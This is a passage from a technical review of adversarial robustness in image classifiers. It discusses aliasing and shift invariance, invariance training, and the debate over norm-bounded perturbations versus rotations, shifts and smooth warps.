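where K is the sum of B over all positions and is the same for every x_i. The sum on the left does not change when the image shifts, so the sum of the kept values doesn't either. By the sampling theorem, a standard result in signal processing, reconstruction is possible only if the layer samples at least twice as often as the fastest oscillation in the response. When it samples less often, fine patterns turn into false coarse ones. This is aliasing, the effect that makes wheels in films appear to spin backwards.

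Azulay and Weiss extend the argument to transformations that move parts of an image by different amounts, provided that everything a filter responds to moves together. Smooth warps roughly meet this condition when neighbouring pixels move almost identically. Aliasing could therefore also contribute to stAdv's success, though the stAdv warps of larger photographs vary too much between neighbouring pixels for the argument to apply exactly.

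### How often one pixel matters

To measure the effect, Azulay and Weiss shrank 1,000 ImageNet photographs, placed each on a black background and moved it by one pixel, without searching for a harmful direction. For some networks, the predicted label changed on almost 30% of images. When they instead cut a window from each photograph at its usual scale and moved the window by one pixel, the six networks changed their predictions far less often, for instance on 6.1% of images for one version of ResNet-50 and 14% for another.

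When Azulay and Weiss trained simple classifiers on the responses of early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time. The rate increased for later layers, as the sampling explanation predicts.

The other half of Azulay and Weiss's explanation, besides subsampling, is bias in the training data. Training exposes a network to each photograph at many positions, so it could in principle learn filters that avoid aliasing, but they found that networks learn this stability only for images similar to the training set. ImageNet has a strong photographer's bias, and almost all its pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the dog's face in the centre. The chance that a one-pixel shift changed the label was close to zero for test images that closely resembled training images, but approached 30% for the least typical images, even at the usual scale.

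This complicates the contrast between missing invariance and properties of the data. The architecture makes the failures possible, and training doesn't correct them because the photographs cover too narrow a range. But a gap in the data isn't a useful feature. If no training photograph shows a distant terrier, the network may respond to one erratically, and that response need not reflect any pattern that predicts a label.

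### Repairing the architecture

Zhang proposes blurring the responses before subsampling to fix this. In the example above, blurring with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 changes the first output to 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the second to 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. They still differ, but both now add up to 3.

A network's consistency is how often it gives two shifted copies of an image the same label. On ImageNet, the strongest of three blur filters raised a ResNet-50's consistency by 2.1 percentage points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6. The filters also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, although blurring removes information. The gains were larger for a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 without shifted images, where the widest filter raised consistency from 88.1% to 98.1% and accuracy on unshifted images from 91.6% to 93.0%. When the network was trained with shifted images,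 consistency still rose, from 96.6% to 98.8%, but accuracy fell slightly.

When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's ImageNet networks, a one-pixel shift still changed the label of about 15% of shrunken photographs. They blame the nonlinear steps between convolutions. Suppose an object produces a single spike, which the blur spreads into the values 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Subsampling keeps every second value, which leaves 4 and 4 if the spike is in one position, and 1, 6 and 1 if it is one pixel away. Both add up to 8, so the blur has kept the total the same despite the shift. But if the next layer responds only to values above 5, it responds to the shifted spike and not to the original.

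Other designs remove the problem completely for certain shifts. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020), by Chaman and Dokmanić, chooses which positions to keep based on the image's content. In Zhang's example, a rule that always kept the set of values with the larger sum would choose 1, 1, 1, 1 wherever the row started. The method gives perfect invariance without blur, as long as pixels that leave one side of the image return on the other. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) also covers shifts by fractions of a pixel. It replaces the usual nonlinear steps, whose sharp thresholds create arbitrarily fine detail, with polynomials. Squaring a wave, for example, only doubles its frequency.

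The cleanest comparison comes from Azulay and Weiss, who trained two small networks on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, one with subsampling and one without. Both reached an accuracy of about 80%, but only the network without subsampling was perfectly invariant to translation, even for images shrunk to sizes absent from the training data.

That fix requires too much computation for large images. It also covers only translation, and the sampling theorem does not imply that a network will recognize a tilted truck.

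### Large models and realistic shifts

When a camera turns slightly, a column of pixels leaves one side of the frame and a new column enters on the other, so the picture doesn't wrap around. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by moving a 224 by 224 pixel window within 256 by 256 pixel photographs. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stays fully visible in every window, and looked for the worst shift within a given range.

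They report that shifting an image by one pixel significantly changes its internal representation in leading models for about 40% of images. They counted a change as significant if a different photograph became the image's nearest neighbour, meaning the one with the most similar representation among 1,300 photographs of the same class. This is a demanding test, because two photographs of bees can be almost equally close to the image, and a tiny change can then reverse their order. The models' predicted labels changed much less often.

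| Model | Accuracy | Nearest neighbour changes (1 pixel) | Label changes (1 pixel) | Label changes (up to 9 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.74% | 53.7% | 13.6% | 30.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.33% | 43.0% | 14.6% | 34.8% |
| DINOv2 | 84.11% | 37.6% | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| Alias-free network | 74.91% | 10.2% | 2.7% | 12.3% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.43% | 4.9% | 1.2% | 10.6% |

OpenCLIP still had the problem after training on two billion image-caption pairs, so scale alone had not removed it by 2024. The alias-free network was far more stable, but not perfectly stable, because its guarantee covers only shifts that wrap around.

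The last row shows Shifman and Weiss's own method, which leaves the network unchanged. A fixed formula scores every 140-by-140-pixel window in the image, and the network receives only the highest-scoring one. After a one-pixel shift, nearly all the same windows remain, so the same one usually scores highest and the network receives identical input. The formula doesn't need to find the object, since multiplying each window by a fixed random pattern works almost as well as using a filter that picks out large blobs.

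An attacker can succeed only if the winning window lies near the border, where it can leave the picture or lose to a newcomer. For an image n pixels wide, a window k pixels wide, shifts of up to Δ pixels and a score that is equally likely to peak anywhere, Shifman and Weiss prove that the probability of success is at most

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2$$

With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, this is 1 − (83/87)², or about 9%. The measured rate for DINOv2 was lower, at 4.9%, because the network sometimes gives the same result for two different windows. The guarantee weakens quickly for larger shifts and doesn't cover shifts by a fraction of a pixel.

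### Whether a repairable fault can be a feature of the data

These repairs need no new photographs, but that alone doesn't show that the data wasn't at fault, because a defender can make a network ignore a pattern whether or not the pattern is informative. Adversarial training, for example, also uses only the original photographs. It repairs much of the vulnerability to PGD, even though the relabelling experiments show that PGD changes features that do predict labels.

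The repair's effect on natural accuracy is more revealing. If the sensitivity to position carried useful information, removing it should lower natural accuracy, as adversarial training against PGD does. But Zhang's blur raised ImageNet accuracy, and the small network without subsampling lost none. Crop selection lowered DINOv2's accuracy by about 1.7 points, but a smaller window also shows less of the scene. In a version for wrap-around shifts, Shifman and Weiss's model was completely consistent and 83.9% accurate, compared with 84.1% for the unmodified model.

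On the striped images, where phase gives the class, crop selection with wrap-around shifts would choose the same window for both classes. The class information would be lost, and accuracy would drop to 50%. Nothing like this happens with photographs, so an object's exact pixel position probably gives networks very little information about its class.

The test has a weakness, because a network that loses one useful feature may find another that works equally well, and accuracy would then stay the same even though the lost feature was predictive. The results therefore make a data-based explanation of one-pixel failures unlikely but don't exclude it. They also provide little evidence about rotations, where a useful feature is easier to imagine. For example, trucks in photographs nearly always have horizontal edges along the bottom. A network that relied on those edges would be using a real regularity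 in CIFAR-10, and a 30-degree rotation would remove it.

### Training for invariance

Rotations have no remedy as simple as a blur, but a training program can penalize a network for changing its output. Yang and colleagues add such a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \max_{T \in \mathcal{T}} d\bigl(f(T(x)),\, f(x)\bigr)\right]$$

Here f(x) is the network's output for the image, d measures how far two outputs differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Adversarial training uses the true label, but this penalty depends only on whether the outputs agree, even if both are wrong. In the version below, the program tries ten random rotations and shifts of each image and uses the one that changes the output most. SVHN is a set of street-level photographs of house numbers.

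| Training | SVHN, natural | SVHN, grid search | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.48% | 18.85% | 92.11% | 9.52% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 93.97% | 82.60% | 89.93% | 58.29% |
| Worst-of-10 | 96.03% | 90.35% | 91.76% | 71.17% |
| Ordinary loss with penalty | 96.00% | 92.27% | 90.83% | 77.34% |

Invariance training thus raised both natural accuracy and accuracy under grid search on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy under grid search by 68 percentage points but lowered natural accuracy by 1.3. Yang and colleagues chose λ by accuracy under grid search on the test images, which slightly overstates the penalty's benefit. The penalty still beat worst-of-10 training over a wide range of λ.

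An ordinary network trained this way also did better than networks with invariance built in. On CIFAR-10, G-ResNet scored 16.85% under the grid, and 71.64% when Yang and colleagues added random rotations to its training. Its built-in invariance to quarter turns evidently helps little with rotations up to 30 degrees.

Yang and colleagues also prove that robustness to transformations need not reduce natural accuracy. They assume unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any invariant function. They divide all images into separate sets, each containing the versions of one image that differ only by small transformations, and assume that the label probabilities are the same throughout a set. The best prediction for an image depends only on those probabilities, so the best natural classifier can give every image in a set the same output. Moving an image within its set then doesn't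 help an attacker, so this classifier is also the best one under attack. Norm balls don't divide images in this way, because the balls around a cat image and a dog image can overlap.

The requirement about labels connects this theory to the feature account. If it holds, position and angle provide no further information about the label once the set is known, so a classifier that fails under a small rotation depends on something uninformative, much like the useless component in Goh's mixed feature. The striped images violate the requirement, because a one-pixel shift turns a typical image of one class into a typical image of the other.

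House numbers satisfy this condition well, since a digit keeps its label under a small tilt and SVHN contains digits at many angles. CIFAR-10 is less clear, because a tilted truck is still a truck but tilted trucks rarely appear in the data, so the ordinary loss does little to train a network to treat them alike. The best classifier with unlimited data could be invariant without losing accuracy, but a real network trained on 50,000 images may learn horizontal edges more easily than a shape at any angle. That could explain the small loss of natural accuracy, though Yang and colleagues did not test this.

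### Stability to smooth deformations

The experiments so far involve whole-image movements. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, studied smooth warps instead (a diffeomorphism is a smooth deformation that can be undone). They generated random warps by adding up sine waves with random strengths, keeping the image's borders fixed and the typical displacement at about one pixel. They then compared each network's response to a warp with its response to random pixel noise:

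$$R_f = \frac{\langle \|f(\tau x) - f(x)\|^2 \rangle}{\langle \|f(x + \eta) - f(x)\|^2 \rangle}$$

The angle brackets stand for a typical value over many images, τx is the warped image, and η is noise whose L2 norm equals the average pixel change the warps cause. An R_f of 1 means the network reacts equally to the warps and the noise.

Before training, R_f was close to 1 for every modern architecture. After training it was usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so the typical change in output was about three to ten times smaller for a warp than for equally large noise. This held with or without shifted and cropped training images. Simple fully connected networks, which have no convolutions, never became less sensitive to warps than to noise. Among 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between R_f and test error was 0.97 on logarithmic scales, and the error was roughly 0.2 times the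 square root of R_f.

Good classifiers therefore learn considerable stability to smooth warps even when training includes no penalty for instability. The simplest form of the claim, that training never teaches invariance, is wrong. But R_f is a ratio, and it can fall because a network becomes more sensitive to noise. Petrini and colleagues found that networks trained on more CIFAR-10 images always became more sensitive to noise, while their sensitivity to warps rose in some cases and fell in others. Neither sensitivity alone predicted test error nearly as well as the ratio did.

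The measurements also concern typical warps, whereas stAdv searches for a harmful one. A network can be stable under almost all small warps and still change its label under a few. Petrini and colleagues suggest building attacks from their deformations to test whether networks that withstand them also have a lower R_f, but they did not run the experiment.

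## The view that norm-bounded robustness is too narrow a goal

The feature account and the invariance account both try to explain why warps fool classifiers. Some researchers argue that, whatever the cause, the field has defined robustness too narrowly, because a network can resist every change inside a norm ball and still mislabel a tilted photograph. Their arguments concern what people see, how classifiers behave when conditions change, and what real attackers do.

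### Changes that people ignore and changes that they notice

A norm ball excludes harmless changes such as a one-pixel shift. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that research on adversarial examples needs broader notions of similarity than pixel-wise distance. As a next step, they suggest combining pixel-wise distance with rotations and translations. They also argue that norm-bounded perturbations are contrived and unlikely to arise without an attacker, whereas objects in real photographs are often off-centre.

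A ball can also be too large, because it may contain images that people would label differently from the original. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call these invariance-based adversarial examples. The true class changes but the classifier's answer stays the same, which is the reverse of the usual definition.

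Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, describe a trivial case, a classifier that assigns every image the same label. No perturbation can change its output, but it is useless. A more realistic case is an MNIST classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether its value is above 0.5. This erases most small changes, which makes the classifier very robust in an L∞ ball. But it also erases strokes drawn in dark grey, so an image that people read as a 4 can become identical to a 1.

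Tramèr and colleagues looked for class-changing images inside a norm ball. For each MNIST digit, they found the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts of that training digit, then changed the original to resemble it as far as the budget allowed. They also edited some digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an image counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, 21% of the automated images and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. With a budget of 0.4, 37% and 88% did. Contrast probably explains much of the increase. At 0.3, an old white stroke can fade to 0.7 while a new one rises to 0.3, but at 0.4 they can reach 0.6 and 0.4, which look much more alike.

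On the successful automated images at 0.3, an undefended network matched the human label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained with PGD for that budget never did. These rates come from only about 21 images. One certified defence has a proof that it labels 87% of the test digits correctly and keeps those labels under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on all 100 automated images at that budget, and it gave the original label for 96% of them but the human label for only 63%. On the 50 handmade images, it matched the human label 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees that the label stays the same even where the correct label has changed.

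Choosing a better ε does not solve the problem. Let 𝒪(x) be the label people would give an image, or ⊥ if they could not label it, and let y be the true label of x. The smallest change that gives x a new class has the size

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

Let ε*(x) be the distance from x to the nearest image of another class. A slightly shifted copy of x may be further from x than ε*(x), although people give it the same label as x. A classifier that is robust within a budget below ε*(x) can therefore still fail on the shifted copy. If the budget is above ε*(x), a classifier that is robust throughout the ball around x must mislabel the nearest image of another class.

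A better distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an ideal one is as hard as solving the classification task. Suppose some distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. A classifier could then label any new image correctly using one labelled example per class, by choosing the label of the nearest example.

Excessively stable classifiers can still score well on test data because some robust features predict the label without defining the class. In MNIST, for example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps identify an 8 and remains informative under changes of up to 0.4. In a simplified version of the researchers' mathematical example, the sign of x₁, which is always +0.5 or −0.5, defines the true class, while x₂ is +1 or −1 and happens to match the class in 99% of the data. A classifier that uses only x₂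 stays 99% accurate, measured against the original labels, under any L∞ change below 1. But changing x₁ by just over 0.5 is enough to alter the true class, and the classifier's prediction stays the same.

These experiments do not show that the usual CIFAR-10 ball of radius 8/255 contains class-changing images. Tramèr and colleagues cite such changes at 25/255 and 32/255 on CIFAR-10, and at 16/255 on ImageNet, where a perturbation can make a cat look like a shower curtain print. The objection that norm balls exclude harmless changes holds for any budget small enough to be useful, but whether they also include class-changing ones depends on the budget, and the direct evidence that they do comes from MNIST.

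### Fog, contrast and superficial statistics

Critics of Ilyas and colleagues saw non-robust features as one case of a more general problem. A classifier learns whatever superficial statistics predict the label in its training data, and it fails when an attacker or the weather disturbs them. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) show how well such statistics can predict labels. They filtered ImageNet photographs until only the finest detail remained, which is nearly invisible to people, and networks trained and tested on these images were still over 50% accurate. When only coarse blobs of colour remained, accuracy exceeded 30%.

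If adversarial training merely shifts a network from relying on one kind of statistic to another, it should help with some disturbances and hurt with others. Yin and colleagues tested this by adding wave patterns of different frequencies to CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training made the network much less sensitive to high-frequency patterns, which vary quickly from pixel to pixel, but more sensitive to the lowest-frequency ones. Fog and contrast changes are mostly low-frequency. The researchers also tested on CIFAR-10-C, which has images with 15 kinds of damage at five strengths. The table gives accuracies averaged over the strengths.

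| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.26% | 87.25% |
| Fog | 89.97% | 72.63% |
| Contrast change | 82.25% | 77.00% |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 82.75% |
| Glass blur | 56.77% | 80.17% |
| Average of all 15 kinds of damage | 77.28% | 80.95% |

Critics of norm balls have quoted a larger drop in fog, from 85.7% to 55.3%. Yin and colleagues attribute the same two figures to the most severe contrast change, citing an earlier study. Neither attribution fits Yin and colleagues' own measurements well. Their ordinary network scored 74.29% in the thickest fog, and its average over all strengths of contrast change was already below 85.7%. The figures probably come from different networks, so the averages in the table are more reliable.

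Those averages support a weaker claim than the quoted drop suggests. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 9 percentage points, and fog was the only one of the 15 kinds of damage for which accuracy fell by more. Average accuracy on damaged images rose, but the mean corruption error was 8% worse. That measure divides each error rate by the ordinary network's before averaging, so the near tripling of the error rate in fog, from 10.0% to 27.4%, counts for more than the halving under glass blur. Whether adversarial training made the network more or less robust to damage in general therefore depends on how the results are averaged.

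Training on a wider variety of changes gave better results. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, raised average accuracy on corrupted images to 86.13%, even though its designers had tuned it for accuracy on ordinary images and Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes. But choosing which changes to train on is not simple. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequencies as fog, its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.29% to 46.26%.

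These tests use fixed kinds of damage and do not search for the worst case, so they do not measure accuracy under attack. They show that resistance to pixel noise need not carry over to an ordinary change of conditions, such as fog. Fog does not warp the image, however, so evidence about warps has to come from spatial attacks.

### What a real attacker would do

Many papers justify norm-bounded defences on security grounds. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attacks would follow the rules those papers set. They sorted attackers by the kinds of input each is free to submit.

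| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A version of a given image that people cannot tell from the original | No compelling example found |
| Any altered version that keeps the content of the original | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks normal to a person | Wearing a disguise to pass face recognition while guards watch |
| Anything that carries certain content | Sending spam or malware |
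| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

The norm ball fits the top row best, but still poorly, because it excludes many warps that people would hardly notice. Attackers may prefer a subtle change because it is easier to deny or takes longer to detect, but in these scenarios they do not need one. Video pirates crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers accept the result. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it.

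This argument applies much more to some spatial attacks than to others. A crop or a 30-degree rotation is a crude, visible change that a pirate might use. A smooth warp that people cannot see belongs in the same category as faint pixel noise, so stAdv is open to the same objection as PGD.

Gilmer and colleagues also attacked Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network without limiting their changes to a norm ball. When they altered only background pixels and left the digit readable, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six tries.

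An attacker may not need to alter images at all, and can instead submit ordinary ones until the classifier makes a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Mądry and colleagues' best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network mislabels more than twice as many unaltered images as the ordinarily trained one, so each try is more than twice as likely to succeed against it.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with this point in a separate passage. He argues that ordinary test images do not represent the conditions in which a system will operate, and that a designer should consider how often attackers will appear and how easily they can find and repeat an error. For example, with the accuracies that Ilyas and colleagues measured for an L2 budget of 0.5, adversarial training reduces total errors if more than about 5.9% of inputs come from PGD attackers. If attackers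 rotate images instead, the calculation requires different accuracies, and adversarial training may increase total errors.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no perturbation set. Defenders would submit a classifier that answers "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers, with full access to the classifier, could submit any image, and would win if every human judge saw an unambiguous bird and the classifier confidently answered "bicycle", or the reverse. To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, the classifier had to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly. The main prize would go to the first defence that survived 90 days. A warm-up round used three fixed attacks, including the rotations and translations of Engstrom and colleagues. This design replaces the distance with human judgement, which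 visual similarity was supposed to represent.

The security argument rests partly on a failure to find examples, and in 2018 Gilmer and colleagues allowed that a realistic case for invisible changes might still emerge. They describe their scenarios as rough sketches by people without full knowledge of the systems involved. Mangal, Leino and colleagues defend norm balls in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), but the physical attacks they list, such as patterned eyeglasses that defeat face recognition and patches that make a stop sign read as a speed limit, also involve visible changes.

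### The case for keeping norm balls

If a norm ball is small enough that every image in it shows the same object as the original, a program can check the classifier's answers against the original's label. The contest of Brown and colleagues, by contrast, needs human judges for every attack. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge the advantage of automatic checking, and also that clear numerical rules helped the field grow.

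Fixed rules also make defences comparable. *RobustBench* (2020), a standardized benchmark, describes robustness to small Lp perturbations as necessary but not sufficient. It also repeats a critique that faulted an earlier benchmark for, among other things, testing defences against perturbations other than those used in training. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) similarly holds that an attack outside a defence's stated perturbation set does not break the defence, though it is useful research because it may reveal that the defence has little practical value. By this standard, a successful rotation attack on a PGD-trained network does not refute its designers' claims.

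Results have been harder to compare than this suggests. Finding the exact worst case in a norm ball is computationally intractable in general, and Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported. Mangal and colleagues see certification as the way out of this cycle of defences and attacks. They define verified robust accuracy as the share of images that a classifier labels correctly and provably labels the same way throughout the ball. No norm-bounded attacker can push accuracy below that share if images of different classes are far enough apart and the true label is constant inside each ball. The MNIST experiments of Tramèr and colleagues violated the last condition, so a classifier could have a correct guarantee of 87% and still agree with people only 12% of the time.

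Mangal and colleagues call norm-bounded robustness a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. This is sound if the norm ball is so small that nobody can see the difference between two images in it, because a classifier that labels them differently has made a mistake, however well it handles rotations. But passing the test is less informative than failing it. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the norm-ball metric meant it as an easily measured toy problem and hoped that its solutions would generalize. The best defences instead optimized the metric directly and did not seem to carry over to other attacks.

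Another defence is that norm balls provide the tools for studying other changes. Certification methods for rotations, for example, bound the angle instead of the pixel values. This supports norms as a mathematical technique but does not show that pixel values are the right thing to bound.

Both sides agree that nobody can define visual similarity exactly. Mangal and colleagues add that a neural network could not be used to assess it, because an attacker might fool both that network and the classifier. They conclude that researchers should keep a simple set of perturbations about which they can prove things. Tramèr and colleagues conclude from the same difficulty that aiming for norm-bounded robustness may be futile as a way to resist arbitrary adversarial examples. These positions conflict only if norm-bounded robustness is meant to represent robustness in general. Jacobsen and colleagues,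 for example, call it a useful benchmark task in the same paper that shows its side effects.

### Compatibility with either explanation of warps

The case for a broader definition of robustness holds whether warps exploit non-robust features or a missing invariance. If they exploit non-robust features, researchers need larger perturbation sets to find those features, as Ilyas and his co-authors accepted in their replies to critics. If an invariance is missing, a test that only adds faint noise will not detect that. In either case, a designer who measured only accuracy under PGD would miss a classifier's reliance on the phase of strong stripes.

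However, the practical importance of the definition depends on whether adversarial training with PGD also makes networks resist warps, which is an empirical question. If it did, the norm ball would be an incomplete definition of robustness but a good enough training target.

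## Does robustness to norm-bounded attacks protect against warps?

The narrow reading, in which warps exploit the same features as norm-bounded attacks, predicts that adversarial training with PGD will also help against rotations, shifts and smooth warps. The wide reading makes no prediction. On the missing-invariance view, PGD training should help little or not at all, because it never trains the network on moved objects. Critics of norm balls also expect poor protection, but their argument doesn't depend on this result because they also cite fog, crops and other changes.

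### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues ran their grid search on networks adversarially trained with PGD in an L∞ ball. To correct for natural accuracy, the last two columns of the table give the share of initially correctly classified images that the network still classifies correctly under every transformation in the grid.

| Images | Grid of | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PGD-trained | Share surviving, ordinary | Share surviving, PGD-trained |
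|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotations | 70.98% | 72.03% | 71.5% | 73.0% |
| MNIST | Shifts | 89.80% | 34.13% | 90.4% | 34.6% |
| MNIST | Both | 26.02% | 1.20% | 26.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotations | 24.71% | 20.98% | 26.7% | 26.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Shifts | 66.17% | 59.02% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 2.80% | 6.02% | 3.0% | 7.5% |

On MNIST, PGD training made the network far more vulnerable to shifts. Even a single random shift of up to 3 pixels lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy from 98.65% to 93.72%, while the ordinary network lost less than one percentage point. Engstrom and colleagues don't explain this. Interpolation blur is unlikely to be the main cause, because rotations also blur the digits but did no extra harm.

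On CIFAR-10, the two networks are almost equally vulnerable to rotations. Without the correction for natural accuracy, the PGD-trained network would look 3.7 points worse. It does better under the combined grid, but its 6.02% is far below the 69.17% that worst-of-10 training achieves.

Under grid search, the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network is more accurate than the ordinary one, but gradient search alone would suggest that PGD training does serious harm. Gradient search lowers the ordinary network's accuracy to 62.69% and the PGD-trained network's to 33.24%. A plausible reason is that PGD training smooths the loss, so following the gradient leads to harmful rotations more often.

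### Attacks that add up

Engstrom and colleagues also applied PGD on top of random transformations or the full grid, and the losses in accuracy were approximately additive. For example, if PGD at some budget lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points and a random transformation lowers it by 30, the two together lower it by about 50. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so the losses can add only when their sum is no greater than the accuracy without an attack.

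The researchers describe the two types of perturbation as orthogonal, meaning that robustness to one does not give robustness to the other. Additive losses suggest that the attacks do not succeed on only the same images. If every image that failed under PGD also failed under the transformation, and combining the attacks had no further effect, the total loss in the example would be 30 points. If the failures were independent, accuracy would fall from 100% to 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, a loss of 44 points.

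The additive accuracy losses from combining PGD with rotations don't show that the two attacks exploit different features. Suppose a network's predicted label depends on one feature, which has a value of 1, and changes when that value falls below 0. If PGD and a rotation can each lower the value by 0.6, neither attack changes the label alone, but the combination does. The finding that PGD training didn't make the networks more resistant to rotations is better evidence for orthogonality than the combined attacks are.

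### Smooth warps against trained defences

Xiao and colleagues tested stAdv on networks adversarially trained with single-step attacks, with attacks made against several networks (ensemble adversarial training), or with PGD. The L∞ budgets were 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Images | Fast gradient sign method | Carlini and Wagner attack | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.45–9.0% | 0.86–4.6% | 28.13–50.17% |
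| CIFAR-10 | 4.65–22.8% | 7.61–21.4% | 29.56–49.19% |

The figures are success rates, and the ranges cover nine MNIST networks and six CIFAR-10 networks. Xiao and colleagues conclude that adversarial training defends poorly against warps. But stAdv succeeded at least 98.84% of the time on their undefended networks, so the figures could also mean that adversarial training stops at least half of the warps.

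The right interpretation depends on how Xiao and colleagues made the examples, which their description leaves unclear. They generated examples with full access to a network, then tested the defences "against these samples". They may have rebuilt the warps for each defended network, or reused warps designed for the undefended one. Reused warps would often fail because they were made for a different network, so a success rate of 30% to 50% would understate how often a direct attack could succeed.

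The results of the pixel-value attacks suggest that Xiao and colleagues reused adversarial images made against another network. These attacks succeeded on only about 14% to 15% of CIFAR-10 images against the PGD-trained wide ResNet, whereas Mądry and colleagues' best PGD-trained network mislabelled 54.2% of images under a direct PGD attack with the same budget. This gap is hard to explain if Xiao and colleagues attacked the defended network directly, although requiring the attacks to produce one particular wrong label would also lower the success rates.

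PGD training gave no consistent advantage over single-step or ensemble training. On ResNet-32, stAdv succeeded 49.19% of the time after PGD training, 43.36% after single-step training and 36.89% after ensemble training. On the wide ResNet, the three rates were within about two points. If networks resisted warps by discarding the features that PGD exploits, PGD training should have helped most. This evidence is weak too, because the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks also did worst against the two pixel-value attacks, perhaps because they make more mistakes on any image.

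A warp and a norm ball have no common unit of size, so the gap between stAdv and the pixel-value attacks does not show that warps are inherently stronger. Lowering stAdv's smoothness weight τ would allow rougher warps and probably more successes, just as raising ε would help PGD. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) addresses this by rating a defence relative to networks trained on the attack in question. The same idea works for Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 grid, under which the best network trained on rotations and shifts, without voting, is 71.15% accurate. If that accuracy is scaled to 100, the ordinary network scores about 4 and the PGD-trained one about 8.

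### A trade-off between rotations and pixel noise

PGD training might even make networks less stable when objects move. In *Can we have it all?* (2021), Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues trained networks with increasingly large PGD budgets, then rotated and shifted the test images at random, without searching for the worst case. On MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 categories) and Tiny ImageNet, the share of images that kept the same predicted label fell as the budget rose. TRADES, another form of adversarial training, produced the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

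The harm looks much smaller in the accuracies they report for one CIFAR-10 architecture, VGG16. The table's last column gives accuracy after a random rotation of up to 180 degrees in either direction. The PGD budget is 8/255.

| Training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under random rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.89% | 0.05% | 33.99% |
| Ordinary, with rotated images | 85.00% | 0.00% | 83.78% |
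| PGD | 80.08% | 44.88% | 33.07% |
| PGD, with rotated images | 54.60% | 32.79% | 53.69% |
| PGD, then rotated images | 85.46% | 0.00% | 83.99% |
| Rotated images, then PGD | 81.03% | 45.80% | 33.19% |

PGD training lowered accuracy under rotations by less than one point, while natural accuracy fell by almost 13 points. Relative to natural accuracy, the PGD-trained network was slightly more stable, keeping 41% of it under rotations against 37% for the ordinary network. The share of unchanged labels still fell, but that measure also counts wrong labels that stay the same, so the strength of the trade-off depends on the measure.

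Natural accuracy also has to be taken into account when measuring how training on rotated images affects robustness to PGD. Adding rotated images to PGD training lowered accuracy under PGD from 44.88% to 32.79%, but natural accuracy fell by a larger proportion. Accuracy under PGD was 56% of natural accuracy without the rotated images and 60% with them. The network classified fewer images correctly, but those images were no easier to attack. A supplement to *Can we have it all?* reports that using ten times as many PGD steps lowered both PGD accuracies by less than two points, so a weak attack doesn't explain these figures.

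Training in two stages preserved only the robustness from the second stage. When a PGD-trained network continued training on rotated images without PGD, its accuracy under PGD fell to zero. A network trained in the reverse order lost its resistance to rotations. Evidently, a network can have either kind of robustness without the other. But the comparison did not include a PGD-trained network that continued ordinary training on upright images, and that training might erase resistance to PGD just as completely.

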